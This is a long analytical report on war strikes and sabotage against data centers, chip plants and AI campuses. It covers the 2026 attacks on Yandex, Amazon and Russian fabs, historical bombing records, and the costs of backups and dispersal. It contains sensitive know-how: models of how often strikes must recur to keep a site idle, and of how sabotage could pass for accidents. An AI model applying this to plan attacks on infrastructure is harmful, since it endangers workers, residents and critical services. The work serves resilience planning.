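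The attacks affected Russia's two main developers of large language models, Yandex and Sberbank, but the effect on Russian AI as a whole is uncertain and probably modest. A shortage of servers would also make it more expensive for smaller Russian companies to train or run models. A delay of a few months at Yandex would make little difference to the world's AI progress, because its supercomputers are tiny by current standards. They had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 GPUs in total when they entered the Top500 ranking in 2021. If each A100 counts as roughly a third of an H100, that is equivalent to around 1,200 H100s, or about a thousandth of the computing power of Colossus 2.

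The machines could be moved because the cluster was small. About 3,800 GPUs fit into fewer than 500 servers and draw roughly 3 megawatts, which many existing data centers could supply. The owner of a 1,000-megawatt site could load its racks onto trucks, but would struggle to find another building with enough spare power and cooling to run them.

### From cloud sites to a frontier AI campus

The attacks hit very different companies, but in every case the owner's resources elsewhere determined whether service continued, and data recovery depended on how many copies survived. The condition of the damaged building mattered mainly for the hardware inside.

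| Attack | Grade of loss | Service | Data | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE, March | Damage | Most customers moved elsewhere | Lost in one zone, recovery incomplete in two after 198 days | Amazon still replacing equipment in September |
| Amazon, Bahrain, March and April | Damage | Most customers moved elsewhere | Lost in every zone | Amazon still replacing equipment in September |
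| Datagroup, September | Damage | Continued from backup sites | – | – |
| Cosmonova, September | At least interruption | Stopped, with TV channels off the air | – | – |
| Yandex, October | Damage | Key functions back in 21 days | 2.84% of cloud customers' data lost | Up to 6 months for deliveries (expert guess) |

A frontier AI campus, one of the giant sites where companies train their most capable models, would probably preserve its most valuable data better than these sites did. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. Yandex's customers lost 50,000 times as much data. A company can keep copies of its model weights on several continents at almost no cost, whereas cloud customers often decide that a second copy of everything is too expensive. A company that lost a campus might lose some recent training progress and large working files,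 but it would hardly ever lose the model unless its backup practices were very poor.

Restoring service would be harder after an attack on a large AI data center. Yandex could run a taxi app on almost any ordinary servers, and Amazon's customers could rent machines in dozens of other regions. A training run that uses several hundred thousand accelerators needs them all in one place or closely connected, so the owner would have to stop other work at another campus or train a smaller model. Answering users' questions would be easier to move, because each copy of a model needs only a small number of accelerators, but it would also compete for the remaining capacity.

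Damage that would shut down a small data center might stop only one building on a large campus. But an AI company may have a large share of its training capacity on a single campus, whereas a company like Yandex spreads its services over several cities. A failure of shared power or cooling could also stop undamaged buildings, as happened in Daejeon.

The attacked cloud sites held mostly ordinary servers and storage, and none of the companies has reported how a strike affected liquid-cooled AI racks. Yandex's supercomputers might have provided some evidence, but if the company's account is correct, the fires never reached them.

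Amazon's Gulf sites, the Ukrainian data centers and the Yandex sites were all within reach of an enemy who was already at war and could strike repeatedly. Most frontier campuses are in the United States, far from any such enemy. The campuses planned in the Gulf are more exposed, which may be why the UAE reconsidered its plans. An American owner would also have much better access to new accelerators than Yandex has.

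The two wars also reveal little about what it would take to slow AI development, because the attackers seem to have had other goals. According to Benson, Ukraine wanted to harm the Russian economy. Russia said it was attacking military intelligence. For an attacker who wanted disruption, three weeks without reliable payments and taxis was already a success. An attacker who wanted to slow a rival's AI program would need to keep the rival's accelerators out of use for many months, so the recovery of hardware would matter more than the recovery of consumer services. The evidence on hardware recovery is the weakest, since Yandex's damaged sites have had less than two months to recover and Amazon has not announced a full restoration in the Gulf.

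## Attacks on chip plants and other industry, and the race between strike and repair

Ukraine hit at least three Russian chip plants in 2026, and struck two of them again within four months. An attacker can strike again before a plant is repaired, whereas accidents rarely recur that quickly. The output a plant loses in a war therefore depends on how its repair time compares with the re-attack interval, the time between successful strikes. The Russian strikes are too recent, and the plants' operators disclose too little, to show whether repairs usually keep pace with attacks. Earlier attacks on factories, refineries and nuclear sites are better documented.

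### Three Russian chip plants

On March 10, Ukraine struck Kremniy El, a factory in Bryansk. It was Russia's second-largest producer of microelectronics for the Defense Ministry, according to *Ukraine used Storm Shadow to strike Russia's most irreplaceable weapons factory*, an opinion piece by Tsybulska, the head of a Ukrainian NGO. The regional governor said six people had died and 42 were injured, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Six killed and 42 injured in Ukrainian missile strike on Russian city* (2026).

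Ukraine's General Staff said that fire had spread over about 1,000 square meters of the main production building and destroyed its roof, and that a component store had also burned. The General Staff expected production to stop for about six months, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Strike on Bryansk plant could halt Iskander chip supply for six months* (2026).

Other estimates range widely. Frontliner's *Armed Forces of Ukraine strike Kremniy EL plant in Bryansk* describes the plant's capacity as significantly reduced, a weaker claim than a full stop. Nasha Niva's *Satellite images show aftermath of missile strikes on Bryansk microelectronics plant* (2026) describes a restart as practically impossible without long reconstruction, and the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express expected the plant to be down for years, according to Tsybulska. Most of these estimates come from Ukrainian sources or from satellite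 images, which show roofs but not the machines inside. Still, six months looks optimistic for a plant that lost the roof of its main building. Renesas could buy new machines freely and still needed more than three months to recover from a fire that destroyed 23 of them.

Ukraine hit Kremniy El again on July 7, 119 days after the March strike. The General Staff was still assessing the damage that day (Алєксєєв, 2026, *Сили оборони вдарили по підприємствах ВПК РФ у Брянській області*). If its estimate of six months was right, the second strike came about two months before the plant could have reopened. The General Staff still called the plant a chipmaker, although Tsybulska had written in the spring that it no longer produced any chips. The description may just be standard wording, or Ukraine may have seen signs of repair.

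The July strike was at least the eighth attack on the plant since 2022, by Tsybulska's count. She says the six before March 2026 did no critical damage. A report that a plant "was hit" is therefore weak evidence that it stopped operating.

On June 22, Ukraine struck a semiconductor plant in Voronezh. The governor confirmed at least five deaths and "severe damage to the building" and said most employees had reached a shelter in time, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Electronics Plant in Voronezh, Killing At Least 5* (2026). Satellite images taken the next day showed damage to at least two buildings (RBC-Ukraine's *Satellite images reveal aftermath of Ukrainian missile strike on factory* (2026)). TechNews' *烏克蘭精確攻擊俄羅斯半導體工廠* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on foreign media, said the plant would struggle to resume production, but nobody has published output figures that would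 confirm this.

It is unclear which company's output stopped. The reported target, VZPP-S, shares a building with another chip company, VZPP-Mikron, according to The Insider. VZPP-Mikron belongs to Element, Russia's main chip group, according to UNN's *В Воронеже сообщают о взрывах* (2026). Element's accounts for the first half of 2026 include a production "incident" that cost 1.9 billion roubles, about 12 percent of the group's revenue for the period (CNews, *Главный чиповый холдинг России получил выручку 15,78 миллиарда*, 2026). The strike came eight days before the end of that period, so it could be the incident, but the link is unconfirmed.

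The third plant, Proton in Oryol, makes diodes, transistors and similar parts, and handles every stage from growing crystals to finished devices. Ukraine struck it on October 23. The Moscow Times' Russian service had no damage figures that day in *Украина ударила по одному из крупнейших российских заводов оптоэлектроники в Орле* (2026). The New Voice of Ukraine's *Fire breaks out at Russian electronics plant in Oryol after missile attack* (2026) cites later reports that at least one workshop had critical damage and might be completely destroyed. A second attack followed 15 days later, on November 7. The governor said that production facilities at an Oryol enterprise, which he didn't name, were "partially damaged".

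| Plant | Strikes in 2026 | What Russian officials confirmed | What others reported | Lost output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremniy El, Bryansk | March 10, July 7 | Deaths and injuries in March | Main building burned; six months to years of downtime | Unknown |
| Voronezh | June 22 | Severe damage to a building; at least five deaths | At least two buildings damaged | Unknown |
| Proton, Oryol | October 23, November 7 | Partial damage in November at an unnamed plant | One workshop possibly destroyed in October | Unknown |

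### How far old chip plants resemble new ones

None of these plants could make an AI accelerator. Tsybulska writes that Kremniy El's regular products had features of about 500 nanometers, which was normal in the mid-1990s. TSMC began mass production of its "2-nanometer" generation in late 2025.

Some damage, such as the loss of a roof, would matter as much in a modern fab because it leaves the plant without a clean room. But coarse patterns tolerate more dust and vibration, and simple chips need fewer steps, so an old plant could probably restart in conditions that would ruin advanced chips. In this respect, the Russian cases are likely to understate how long an advanced fab would be down.

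Russia, however, has fewer suppliers of new machines than TSMC, which could order from every major toolmaker, although it might wait years for EUV machines. Tsybulska says that Kremniy El lost Soviet-era machines whose makers no longer exist, and that sanctions stop Russia from ordering replacements. She probably overstates the problem, because she also says that some of the lost equipment came from Planar, a company in Belarus, Russia's closest ally.

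Customers also differ in how soon a plant's loss affects them. Russia had stocks of components, so Tsybulska expects the loss to affect missile production only gradually. Mikron, a plant near Moscow, can make some of the missing parts, and smugglers bring in others. New Russian capacity will be slow to arrive, because Element has postponed a planned power-chip factory by three years, to 2029, according to CNews' *Запуск производства силовой электроники отложили до 2029 года. Требуется «полная пересборка проекта»* (2026).

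### A simple model

Suppose each strike removes a share d of a plant's output, the owner restores it after R months, and successful strikes come every T months. If R is shorter than T, the plant works at reduced output for R months out of every T, and normally for the rest:

average loss = d × R / T

If each strike removes 40 percent of output, repairs take three months and strikes come every six months, the average loss is 0.40 × 3 / 6 = 20 percent. Doubling either the rate of strikes or the repair time doubles the loss.

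When strikes come faster than repairs, damage accumulates, and how much depends on whether the owner can repair the damage from several strikes at once. If strikes come every two months and each takes three months to repair, a plant with enough crews and parts would always have damage from one or two strikes outstanding. The average would be 1.5, and the plant would lose an average of 60 percent of its output. If the plant can repair the damage from only one strike at a time, the backlog keeps growing. From ten months after the first strike, the plant produces nothing until the strikes stop or slow down.

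| Time between strikes | Average loss if repairs can overlap | Average loss with one repair at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10% | 10% |
| 6 months | 20% | 20% |
| 3 months | 40% | 40% |
| 2 months | 60% | Rises to 100% after 10 months |
| 1 month | Rises to 100% after 2 months | Rises to 100% after 2 months |

The model overstates the loss when a plant restarts in stages. If output climbs steadily back to normal over the repair time, the average loss is half what the model predicts. The model also treats every strike as equally damaging, but the damage from strikes on Kremniy El has varied widely.

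For Kremniy El, the time between strikes (T) was about four months, and the repair time (R) was at least six if the General Staff was right. On those figures, the plant would not have returned to full output before the second strike. But two strikes are too few to show a steady campaign, and the model can't predict whether or when a third will come.

### German ball bearings and synthetic fuel

The best long record comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large study of the effects of Allied bombing in the Second World War. Its 1945 summary report on Europe describes two industries that fared very differently.

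Factories around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's ball bearings. Nearly every vehicle, aircraft and machine needs bearings, so Allied planners expected their loss to cripple the war economy. American bombers attacked on August 17, 1943, and in September the Schweinfurt factories made only 35 percent of their previous output, which cut Germany's total by about a third. A second raid did severe damage on October 14, but the attackers lost so many aircraft that they didn't return for four months.

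Germany used the pause to spread production over more sites, draw on large stocks and redesign equipment to use other kinds of bearings. By the autumn of 1944 output was back to its pre-raid level, despite further attacks. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that if the attacks had continued, armaments production would have been badly weakened after two months and stopped after four. Speer had reason to dramatize a crisis that he took credit for solving, and stocks and substitutes might have lasted longer than he feared. But he was probably right that Schweinfurt recovered partly because T had become much longer than planned.

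Machine tools, such as lathes and presses, helped too. The Survey found that bombing damaged buildings far more than the machines inside them. Workers could often dig a heavy machine out of the rubble, clean it and use it again. Germany also had plenty of machine tools, and most factories worked only one shift, so the surviving machines could run longer hours. The survival of machines in damaged buildings is one reason for caution in judging the damage at Kremniy El from satellite images, although a lathe can withstand a falling roof much better than a lithography machine can.

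The synthetic fuel plant at Leuna had no such pause. Bombers first stopped it on May 12, 1944, and hit it again on May 28. By early July workers had restored about 75 percent of its capacity, and then another attack shut it down. The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times, about once every two weeks. Its output averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. The model predicts roughly this result, since the plant needed more than a month to recover from one severe attack.

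Leuna's engineers were no less determined than Schweinfurt's, but by 1944 the Allies could return to Leuna every two weeks, and Germany had no large stocks of fuel to fall back on.

### Refineries and Abqaiq

Ukraine began a sustained campaign against Russian oil refineries in early 2024. Reuters calculated that the attacks had idled almost 14 percent of Russia's refining capacity by the end of March. Two weeks later, repairs had cut this to about 10 percent. Many repairs therefore took only weeks, and Ukraine had to keep striking to prevent a recovery.

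The attacks became much more frequent in 2025. Reuters reported that the attacks and maintenance together put about 20 percent of capacity out of use at their peak between August and October, but that refining fell by only about 6 percent. Russian refineries normally use about four fifths of their capacity, so owners could start idle units to replace damaged ones. Russia also restricted gasoline exports to keep more fuel at home. Some regions still had shortages, because a spare unit in one part of the country can't easily supply drivers in another.

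The refinery record therefore supports the model for individual plants but shows that it overstates the loss to a whole industry. A better estimate subtracts whatever idle capacity the owners can bring into use:

fall in the industry's output ≈ capacity lost − idle capacity put to work

Ukraine was still attacking Russian fuel supplies in 2026. On the night of the July strike on Kremniy El, it also targeted a fuel depot, according to Алєксєєв.

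The disruption in Saudi Arabia in September 2019 was much shorter. An attack on oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais cut the kingdom's output by 5.7 million barrels a day, about half of its production and 5 percent of the world's supply. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, said production was back at its former level 11 days later, although repairs to restore maximum capacity took longer. In the meantime, Aramco supplied customers from its stocks. If half of production had stayed offline for all 11 days, the loss would have been about 5.5 days of normal output. The actual loss was smaller because production came back in stages.

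Abqaiq is good evidence that a rich, well-prepared owner can repair severe damage quickly. But the attackers did not strike again during the repairs, so it does not show whether repairs could keep up with a long campaign. Aramco also had spare parts and engineers close at hand, and much of its heavy equipment had survived.

### Iran's enrichment sites

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment sites in June 2025. These sites resemble fabs more than refineries do, because enrichment uses thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that are delicate and hard to buy. The strikes are the only recent case in which the attackers mainly wanted to delay a technology program for years.

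A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay at months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. In November 2025, Iran's foreign minister said that Iran was not enriching uranium because the attacks had hit its facilities. By then, Iran had produced no known enriched uranium for five months, after less than two weeks of bombing.

Part of the reason may be that Iran had little to gain from visible repairs. An owner who expects the enemy to bomb a rebuilt hall may leave it in ruins, build somewhere secret, or negotiate. In that case the threat of a second strike itself delays repair, so R depends on the owner's expectations as well as on the time it takes to buy equipment. The Gulf war of 2026 then began, so we can't know how quickly Iran would have rebuilt in peace.

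The strikes also may not have destroyed the enriched uranium that the sites had already produced. International inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began. This stock had taken years to produce, but it was small enough to move by truck. The inspectors then lost access and could no longer verify where it was.

Private owners can also give up on repairs. Russian strikes closed a German-owned car-wiring factory in western Ukraine and put 3,600 jobs at risk, according to *Russian strikes close plant of Ukraine's biggest aid backer* (Mukhina, 2026). Wiring factories assemble mostly by hand and need few machines that are hard to replace, so if this one stays closed, the danger of further strikes is a more likely reason than a shortage of equipment.

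### What chip plants and AI data centers could fall back on

Most of the industries that recovered had some combination of spare capacity, stockpiles, substitutes and surviving machines. Advanced fabs and AI data centers have less of most of these.

| | Industries that recovered | Advanced fabs | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | About a fifth of Russian refining; extra shifts in Germany | Very little | Few idle chips, but many doing less urgent work |
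| Stocks | Saudi oil, German bearings | Some finished and half-finished chips | None for compute, but trained models survive if copied |
| Substitutes | Other types of bearings | Older chips, or other fabs after a redesign | Older accelerators and smaller models |
| Surviving machines | Most machine tools in Germany | Doubtful after fire or the loss of a roof | Uncertain, especially after smoke or water damage |

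The fabs' biggest weakness is their lack of spare capacity. Tsybulska notes that TSMC had sold its entire 2026 capacity for its newest chips, so it would have no idle production line to start up. Owners of accelerators are in a better position, because a government or a large cloud company could move some accelerators from less urgent work to an AI lab, much as Russia restricted gasoline exports to protect domestic supply. Total computing capacity would still fall, but the most important work could continue.

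Unlike oil, computing power cannot be stored, so an hour when an accelerator sits idle is lost. But trained models, like Iran's enriched uranium, can outlast the site where they were made.

Damage to machines may be the hardest to judge. Schweinfurt's recovery depended on sturdy tools that worked once cleaned. An EUV machine contains extremely precise mirrors, and soot or a small shift in alignment could ruin parts of it. The Russian strikes provide no evidence on this, because none of the three plants uses EUV. Accelerators are sturdier, and a large site has so many that some would probably survive almost any single strike.

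Slow repair also means an attacker would have to return less often. Keeping a damaged part of a site permanently out of use takes at least one successful strike per repair period, or 12 / R strikes a year if repair takes R months. A refinery unit that takes one month to repair would need 12 strikes a year, while a data center that waits a year for new accelerators would need only one. Services can be restored faster than hardware. Yandex brought back its key functions in about three weeks by moving work to other sites, so an attacker who wanted to keep them down would have needed about 17 successful attacks a year and would have had to find the new sites too. Amazon was still replacing equipment in the Gulf more than six months after the first strikes, so an attacker who wanted only to keep the hardware out of use could have waited that long between attacks.

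This is bad for the owner of a single fab or data center, but it matters less for the AI industry as a whole, because the model assumes an industry of constant size. In 1943 Germany was trying to restore its old output of bearings, whereas AI companies are expanding fast. If an attacker kept one data center closed for a year, the rival's total capacity would still grow unless the attacks also reached the new sites or the fabs that supply them.

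## Sabotage by insiders and small groups

Missiles and drones have hit data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia, but most of the largest AI sites are in the United States, far from enemy launchers. Distance protects them less from sabotage, because employees and contractors already have access to the site. Saboteurs may also escape blame, which is hard for a country that fires missiles. Yet most documented sabotage has caused local interruptions lasting hours or days, and no insider or small group is publicly confirmed to have put a large data center or an advanced fab out of operation for months.

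### Power cuts in Berlin and Grenoble

Arsonists have twice cut off power to a large part of Berlin. One attack, in September 2025, hit the power supply around the Adlershof technology park. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) puts the damage at tens of millions of euros. According to the blog flyingpenguin, about 50,000 households were affected and the outage lasted about 60 hours.

The second attack, on January 3, 2026, caused the city's longest outage since 1945. It cut power to about 45,000 households and more than 2,200 businesses, including 74 care homes (Frymark, *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*). Two thirds of the households still had no power on Monday, two days later, and about 24,700 had none on Tuesday, when federal prosecutors announced a terrorism investigation (DW, *Berlin blackout*, 2026). Workers completed a temporary repair on Wednesday.

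An extremist network called Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility for the outage. According to Lubrano, the group said it wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and AI's energy-intensive data centers. The reported harm fell mostly on residents, who had no heating in January. Unlike most homes, most large data centers have generators for this kind of outage.

Fabs have much less backup power than data centers. In 2022, anarchists cut power around Grenoble, France, to target a microelectronic components company and a semiconductor company. Lubrano says thousands of people and hundreds of businesses lost power but gives no figure for lost chip production. The loss could have been considerable, since chip production in Yokkaichi took weeks to recover from an accidental 13-minute power cut.

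### Attacks on data centers and a telephone hub

Direct attacks on data centers are rarer, and the recent ones did little reported harm. In November 2025, arsonists attacked the construction site of an AI data center in Meudon, near Paris, before the center was in service. In July 2026, activists in the Netherlands threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data center. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) describes the incident but mentions no outage.

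In the United States, violence over data centers has mostly targeted people. The Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026) lists shots fired into an Indianapolis councilman's home and a firebomb thrown at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, but no attack on a working data center. In its May *United States and Canada Overview* (2026), ACLED, a group that monitors political violence, still treated sabotage of the centers themselves as a potential risk.

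The best-known American plot, which failed, was Seth Aaron Pendley's plan to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia in 2021. According to the criminal complaint, Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan, hoped to knock out about 70 percent of the internet, though no single data center carries close to that share. He pleaded guilty in June of that year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to Plotting to Attack Data Centers*, and received a 10-year sentence.

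An attack on a single building can disrupt communications across a region. On December 25, 2020, a man set off a bomb outside an AT&T network hub in downtown Nashville, killing himself. Phone and data services failed over hundreds of miles, according to WHYY's *Nashville bombing spotlights vulnerable voice, data networks*. The failures began hours after the blast, when the building's backup power failed, and a fire and flooding slowed repairs. APCO International's *Nashville Christmas Bombing* says the outage affected emergency calls and internet connections in seven states for 72 hours. The outage disrupted 66 emergency call centers, some of which received no notice from the phone company for six days, according to Urgent Communications' *Tennessee board reports Nashville bombing impact on 911, future plans*.

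The FBI concluded that the bomber acted alone, mainly to end his own life, and found no broader political motive, so he may not have been targeting the network. The outage spread so far because many services depended on one hub, but Nashville's emergency center kept working because its staff quickly rerouted calls.

The Nashville bombing also shows that damage from a crime can take longer to repair than an ordinary equipment failure, because engineers may have to wait for detectives. Tennessee's emergency communications board asked for changes to crime-scene rules so that repair crews could restore service sooner.

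### How a virus stopped TSMC's production

A software problem can stop a fab without breaking any of its machines. A computer virus spread through TSMC's fabs in Taiwan on the evening of August 3, 2018. About 80 percent of the affected tools were working again by the afternoon of August 5 (TSMC, 2018), and all of them by August 6.

The infection was an accident. According to a company statement reposted by Design & Reuse, staff made a mistake while installing software for a new tool, and the virus spread when they connected the tool to the company's network.

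TSMC first expected the incident to reduce its third-quarter revenue by about 3 percent. A day later it lowered the estimate to at most 2 percent, or $170 million, according to Caixin Global's *Taiwan Chipmaker Back Online After Outbreak of Suspected North Korean Virus* (2018). That is less than two days' revenue, and the company expected to make up the delayed shipments in the next quarter. In its annual report, TSMC recorded a final loss of NT$2.6 billion (about $85 million).

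The virus cost TSMC almost as much as the 2024 earthquake, and the recovery took about as long. But nobody had designed the virus to harm a chip plant. An attacker who designed one for that purpose might do more damage, and engineers would need longer to trust the machines again if they didn't know what had gone wrong.

### What insiders have done

Insiders have an advantage over outsiders because they already have access and know how the place works. Most known cases at technology companies involve software, so they are not sabotage as defined here, but they show how much damage one person with access can do. In 2018, a former Cisco engineer deleted 456 of the company's virtual machines. This shut down more than 16,000 customer accounts for up to two weeks and cost Cisco about $2.4 million.

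In 2023, an engineer at Messer North America, an industrial gas supplier, locked the company's administrators out of its network. The company received a demand for $750,000, and a court later sentenced the engineer to 32 months in prison (Topping, 2026, *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*).

Cases from outside the industry are more worrying. In 2012, a shipyard worker in Maine started a fire on the USS Miami, a nuclear submarine docked for repairs. The US Navy scrapped the submarine because the damage was too expensive to fix. In April 2026, a fire in California destroyed a 1.2-million-square-foot warehouse and caused about $500 million in damage. The U.S. Department of Justice charged one man (*Inland Empire Man Federally Charged with Deliberately Setting Fires*), but prosecutors have yet to prove the charges.

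One person can destroy something very large and expensive. Warehouses and half-dismantled submarines burn more readily than a well-protected data hall, but the accidental fires in Strasbourg and Nobeoka show that data centers and fabs can burn badly too. Sabotage that does lasting damage to a large site may therefore be rare because few people with access want to do it, not because it is impossible.

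### How sabotage compares with strikes

Sabotage has reached places that strikes have not, but strikes have done more damage and attackers could repeat them.

| | Strikes | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Three Yandex sites in four days | Usually one site or one district |
| Repeatability | High while the attacker has weapons and the site is in range | Low at the same site |
| Attribution | Usually clear within hours or days | Clear if someone claims it or police make arrests, otherwise often uncertain |
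| Chance of being caught beforehand | Small, though defenders may shoot the weapons down | Substantial, and higher when more people are involved |

Iran's enrichment program has been both sabotaged and bombed. In 2009 and 2010 the Stuxnet computer virus, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, damaged centrifuges at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. Iran's output of enriched uranium still rose in 2010. The bombing of June 2025 apparently stopped enrichment for months.

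But Stuxnet did its damage without starting a war, and for months Iran's engineers apparently did not know what was breaking their machines. A strike can't be hidden this way, so a government that wanted to slow a rival's AI project quietly might accept the smaller effect of sabotage.

Small groups find it hard to repeat their attacks often enough to keep a site closed. Lubrano counts at least 13 attacks by Vulkangruppe since 2011, or about one every 14 months, and they hit different targets. In 2024 the group halted production at Tesla's car factory near Berlin for several days, and Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros. Suppose a group returned to the same factory every 14 months (about 420 days) and stopped all its production for four days each time. By the earlier formula:

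average loss = 1 × 4 / 420 ≈ 1 percent

The Allies had to bomb the Leuna fuel plant about every two weeks to keep it mostly idle. An insider is even less likely than an outside group to attack the same site repeatedly, because investigators will look closely at everyone who had access.

### The chance of being caught beforehand

Police often learn of plots because the plotters talk. A member of the public reported Pendley's online posts, according to HSToday's *Texas Militia Forum Member Charged with Plotting to Blow Up Virginia Data Center*, and the FBI arrested him after he tried to get explosives from one of its undercover employees. In June 2026, a mother's call to police exposed a plot to attack an event at the White House. The alleged plotters' grievances included data centers.

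These cases probably make saboteurs look more careless than they are, because those who tell nobody leave little for police to find. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that counterterrorism agencies look for organizations, funding and known ideologies, and that an angry neighbor or employee may have none of these. Online threats are also a poor guide to who will attack. In a year of monitoring social media, The Soufan Center found hundreds of posts with threatening language about data centers, but they were a small fraction of the discussion and many did not seem credible.

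An attack on many sites would be much harder to keep secret. Suppose a separate team prepares to attack each site, and each team has a 20 percent chance of being exposed first (the number is invented). If the risks are independent:

chance that no team is exposed = (1 − 0.20)^(number of teams)

That gives 80 percent for one team, 33 percent for five and 11 percent for ten. The true chance of the whole plan succeeding would probably be lower, because one arrest often leads to others. Turkish police made 85 arrests after a September 2026 arson attack on a Starlink satellite station in Poland, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*.

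Better security at the sites may also redirect attacks instead of preventing them. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, whose study *Beyond Misuse* was published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center in April 2026, told Newsweek that violence shifts toward "softer, more accessible targets" as companies protect their executives and campuses. He meant mainly local officials, who have no guards and whose addresses are public.

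### Could some of the accidents have been sabotage?

The record might leave out the most successful saboteurs if investigators mistook their work for accidents. The US Navy, for example, first traced the fire on the USS Miami to a vacuum cleaner, and prosecutors charged a worker with arson only about two months later, after a second, smaller fire.

Some data center fires remain unexplained. Investigators never established a definite cause for the Strasbourg fire. A May 2025 fire in one room of an Oregon data center did $250,000 of damage, and its cause was officially "undetermined", according to CRN's *Authorities*. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports a rise that could in principle include some deliberate damage, though accidents should have risen anyway because companies have been building data centers very quickly.

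An unknown cause is weak evidence of sabotage, because fires often destroy the evidence of how they started. Accidents can also be mistaken for sabotage. Caixin Global ran a headline about a "suspected North Korean virus" at TSMC, but the trouble came from a botched installation.

Even if every unexplained fire were sabotage, sabotage would still have caused few lasting losses. The Oregon fire stayed in one room, and even the Strasbourg fire spared part of the site. A months-long loss of a large AI campus would be hard to hide, whatever the cause, because customers and investors would notice.

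Saboteurs who want their work to pass for accidents also can't repeat it often. Suppose a company has 20 sites, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious accidental fire in any year. The chance of at least one fire in a year is about 18 percent, so a single fire would surprise nobody. The chance of three or more in the same year is about 0.1 percent. After a third fire that year, the company would suspect sabotage even if each one looked accidental.

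Small, slow damage would be the hardest sabotage to recognize. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run about four times a day, and a few more interruptions would hardly have stood out. Such sabotage could be happening now, undetected. It might delay a project and waste its engineers' time, but the owner would look for a cause if it took a large part of the site out of service.

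## Ways to protect sites, and what they cost

An AI company can protect its data cheaply with backups and its service at moderate cost with spare sites, but protecting its computers is much harder. Neither measure saves the expensive accelerators in a hall that catches fire. The measures that helped Amazon's and Yandex's customers would therefore leave most of an AI company's investment exposed.

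A hypothetical campus with 1,000 megawatts of IT power gives a basis for comparing prices. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, it would cost $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities.

### Copies of data elsewhere

Large cloud companies charge roughly two cents a month to store a gigabyte, so a second copy of a 2-terabyte AI model costs $40 a month. If the campus also held 100,000 terabytes of training data and working files, a copy of everything would cost about $24 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of the price of the campus.

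Even so, many cloud customers have no backups. Yandex customers used to have to switch them on themselves. Now every new virtual machine (a rented share of a physical computer) comes with backups unless the customer opts out, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). The change is cheap, but machines set up earlier may still have no backups. EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026) notes that Yandex did not disclose how many customers lost data or how it calculated its figures, so it is hard to judge how much more data would have survived with backups.

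Yulia Ryndenkova, technical director of the Russian database company Postgres Professional, told the Moskva news agency that critical databases need copies hundreds of kilometers apart. She advises against keeping backups in the same region or with the same cloud company, and says owners should regularly test that they can restore them.

Laws that require data to stay within national borders can prevent customers from moving to a working region abroad. Many of Amazon's Gulf customers, including government agencies, banks and hospitals, were under such a restriction and had to wait, according to Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. He thinks governments may eventually have to allow foreign backups. Since 2015, Russia has required companies to keep Russians' personal data in databases inside the country. Russia is large enough for copies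 to be far apart, but distance helps less when drones can reach several sites in a week.

A week before Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament allowed the government to move data to foreign clouds. Moving the data protected it from missiles but made Ukraine dependent on network links that Russia could disrupt, according to the Atlantic Council (2026). This is usually a good trade for a small country, because a broken link delays access to the data, while a fire may destroy it.

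### Spare capacity at other sites

Spare capacity at other sites reduces the loss of service. Ryndenkova says a company with copies at distant sites and a tested plan for switching to them can restore its services within hours, even if the damaged building needs months of repairs. Yandex took three weeks, which suggests her estimate holds only if the remaining sites have enough spare capacity.

Fully duplicating the hypothetical campus would cost another $38 billion. A company with five such campuses could add a sixth, which would increase its costs by 20 percent and let it lose any one campus and still have the capacity of five. Companies would probably use the spare campus for less urgent work rather than leave it idle, and stop that work in an emergency, so the net cost of the reserve would be much lower than its purchase price.

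Large cloud companies can already shift work between regions fairly quickly. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that this advantage disappears when governments have built classified military systems into the cloud.

### More and smaller sites

An owner could also divide the campus into five sites of 200 megawatts each. *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* (Stein, 2026) argues that companies should compare costs over a site's lifetime, including the cost of possible attacks. Dispersal then looks less wasteful, because each site is a less valuable target and losing one does less harm. After Ukrainian strikes on its large warehouses, the Russian online retailer Wildberries decided to spread its goods over smaller ones, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. Yandex is also spreading its cloud over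 new sites in Russia's regions.

But smaller sites do not automatically reduce the average loss. Suppose any site, large or small, has a 1 percent chance of destruction each year:

one large site: 1% × $38 billion = $380 million a year

five small sites: 5 × 1% × $7.6 billion = $380 million a year

If the risks are independent, the owner of five sites is about five times as likely to lose a site as the owner of one, but will almost never lose all five. Dispersal lowers the average loss only if attackers are less likely to target smaller sites, or if losing all capacity at once does more than five times the harm of losing a fifth of it. Both are plausible for an AI company, since it could lose its lead while its only large campus was out of use.

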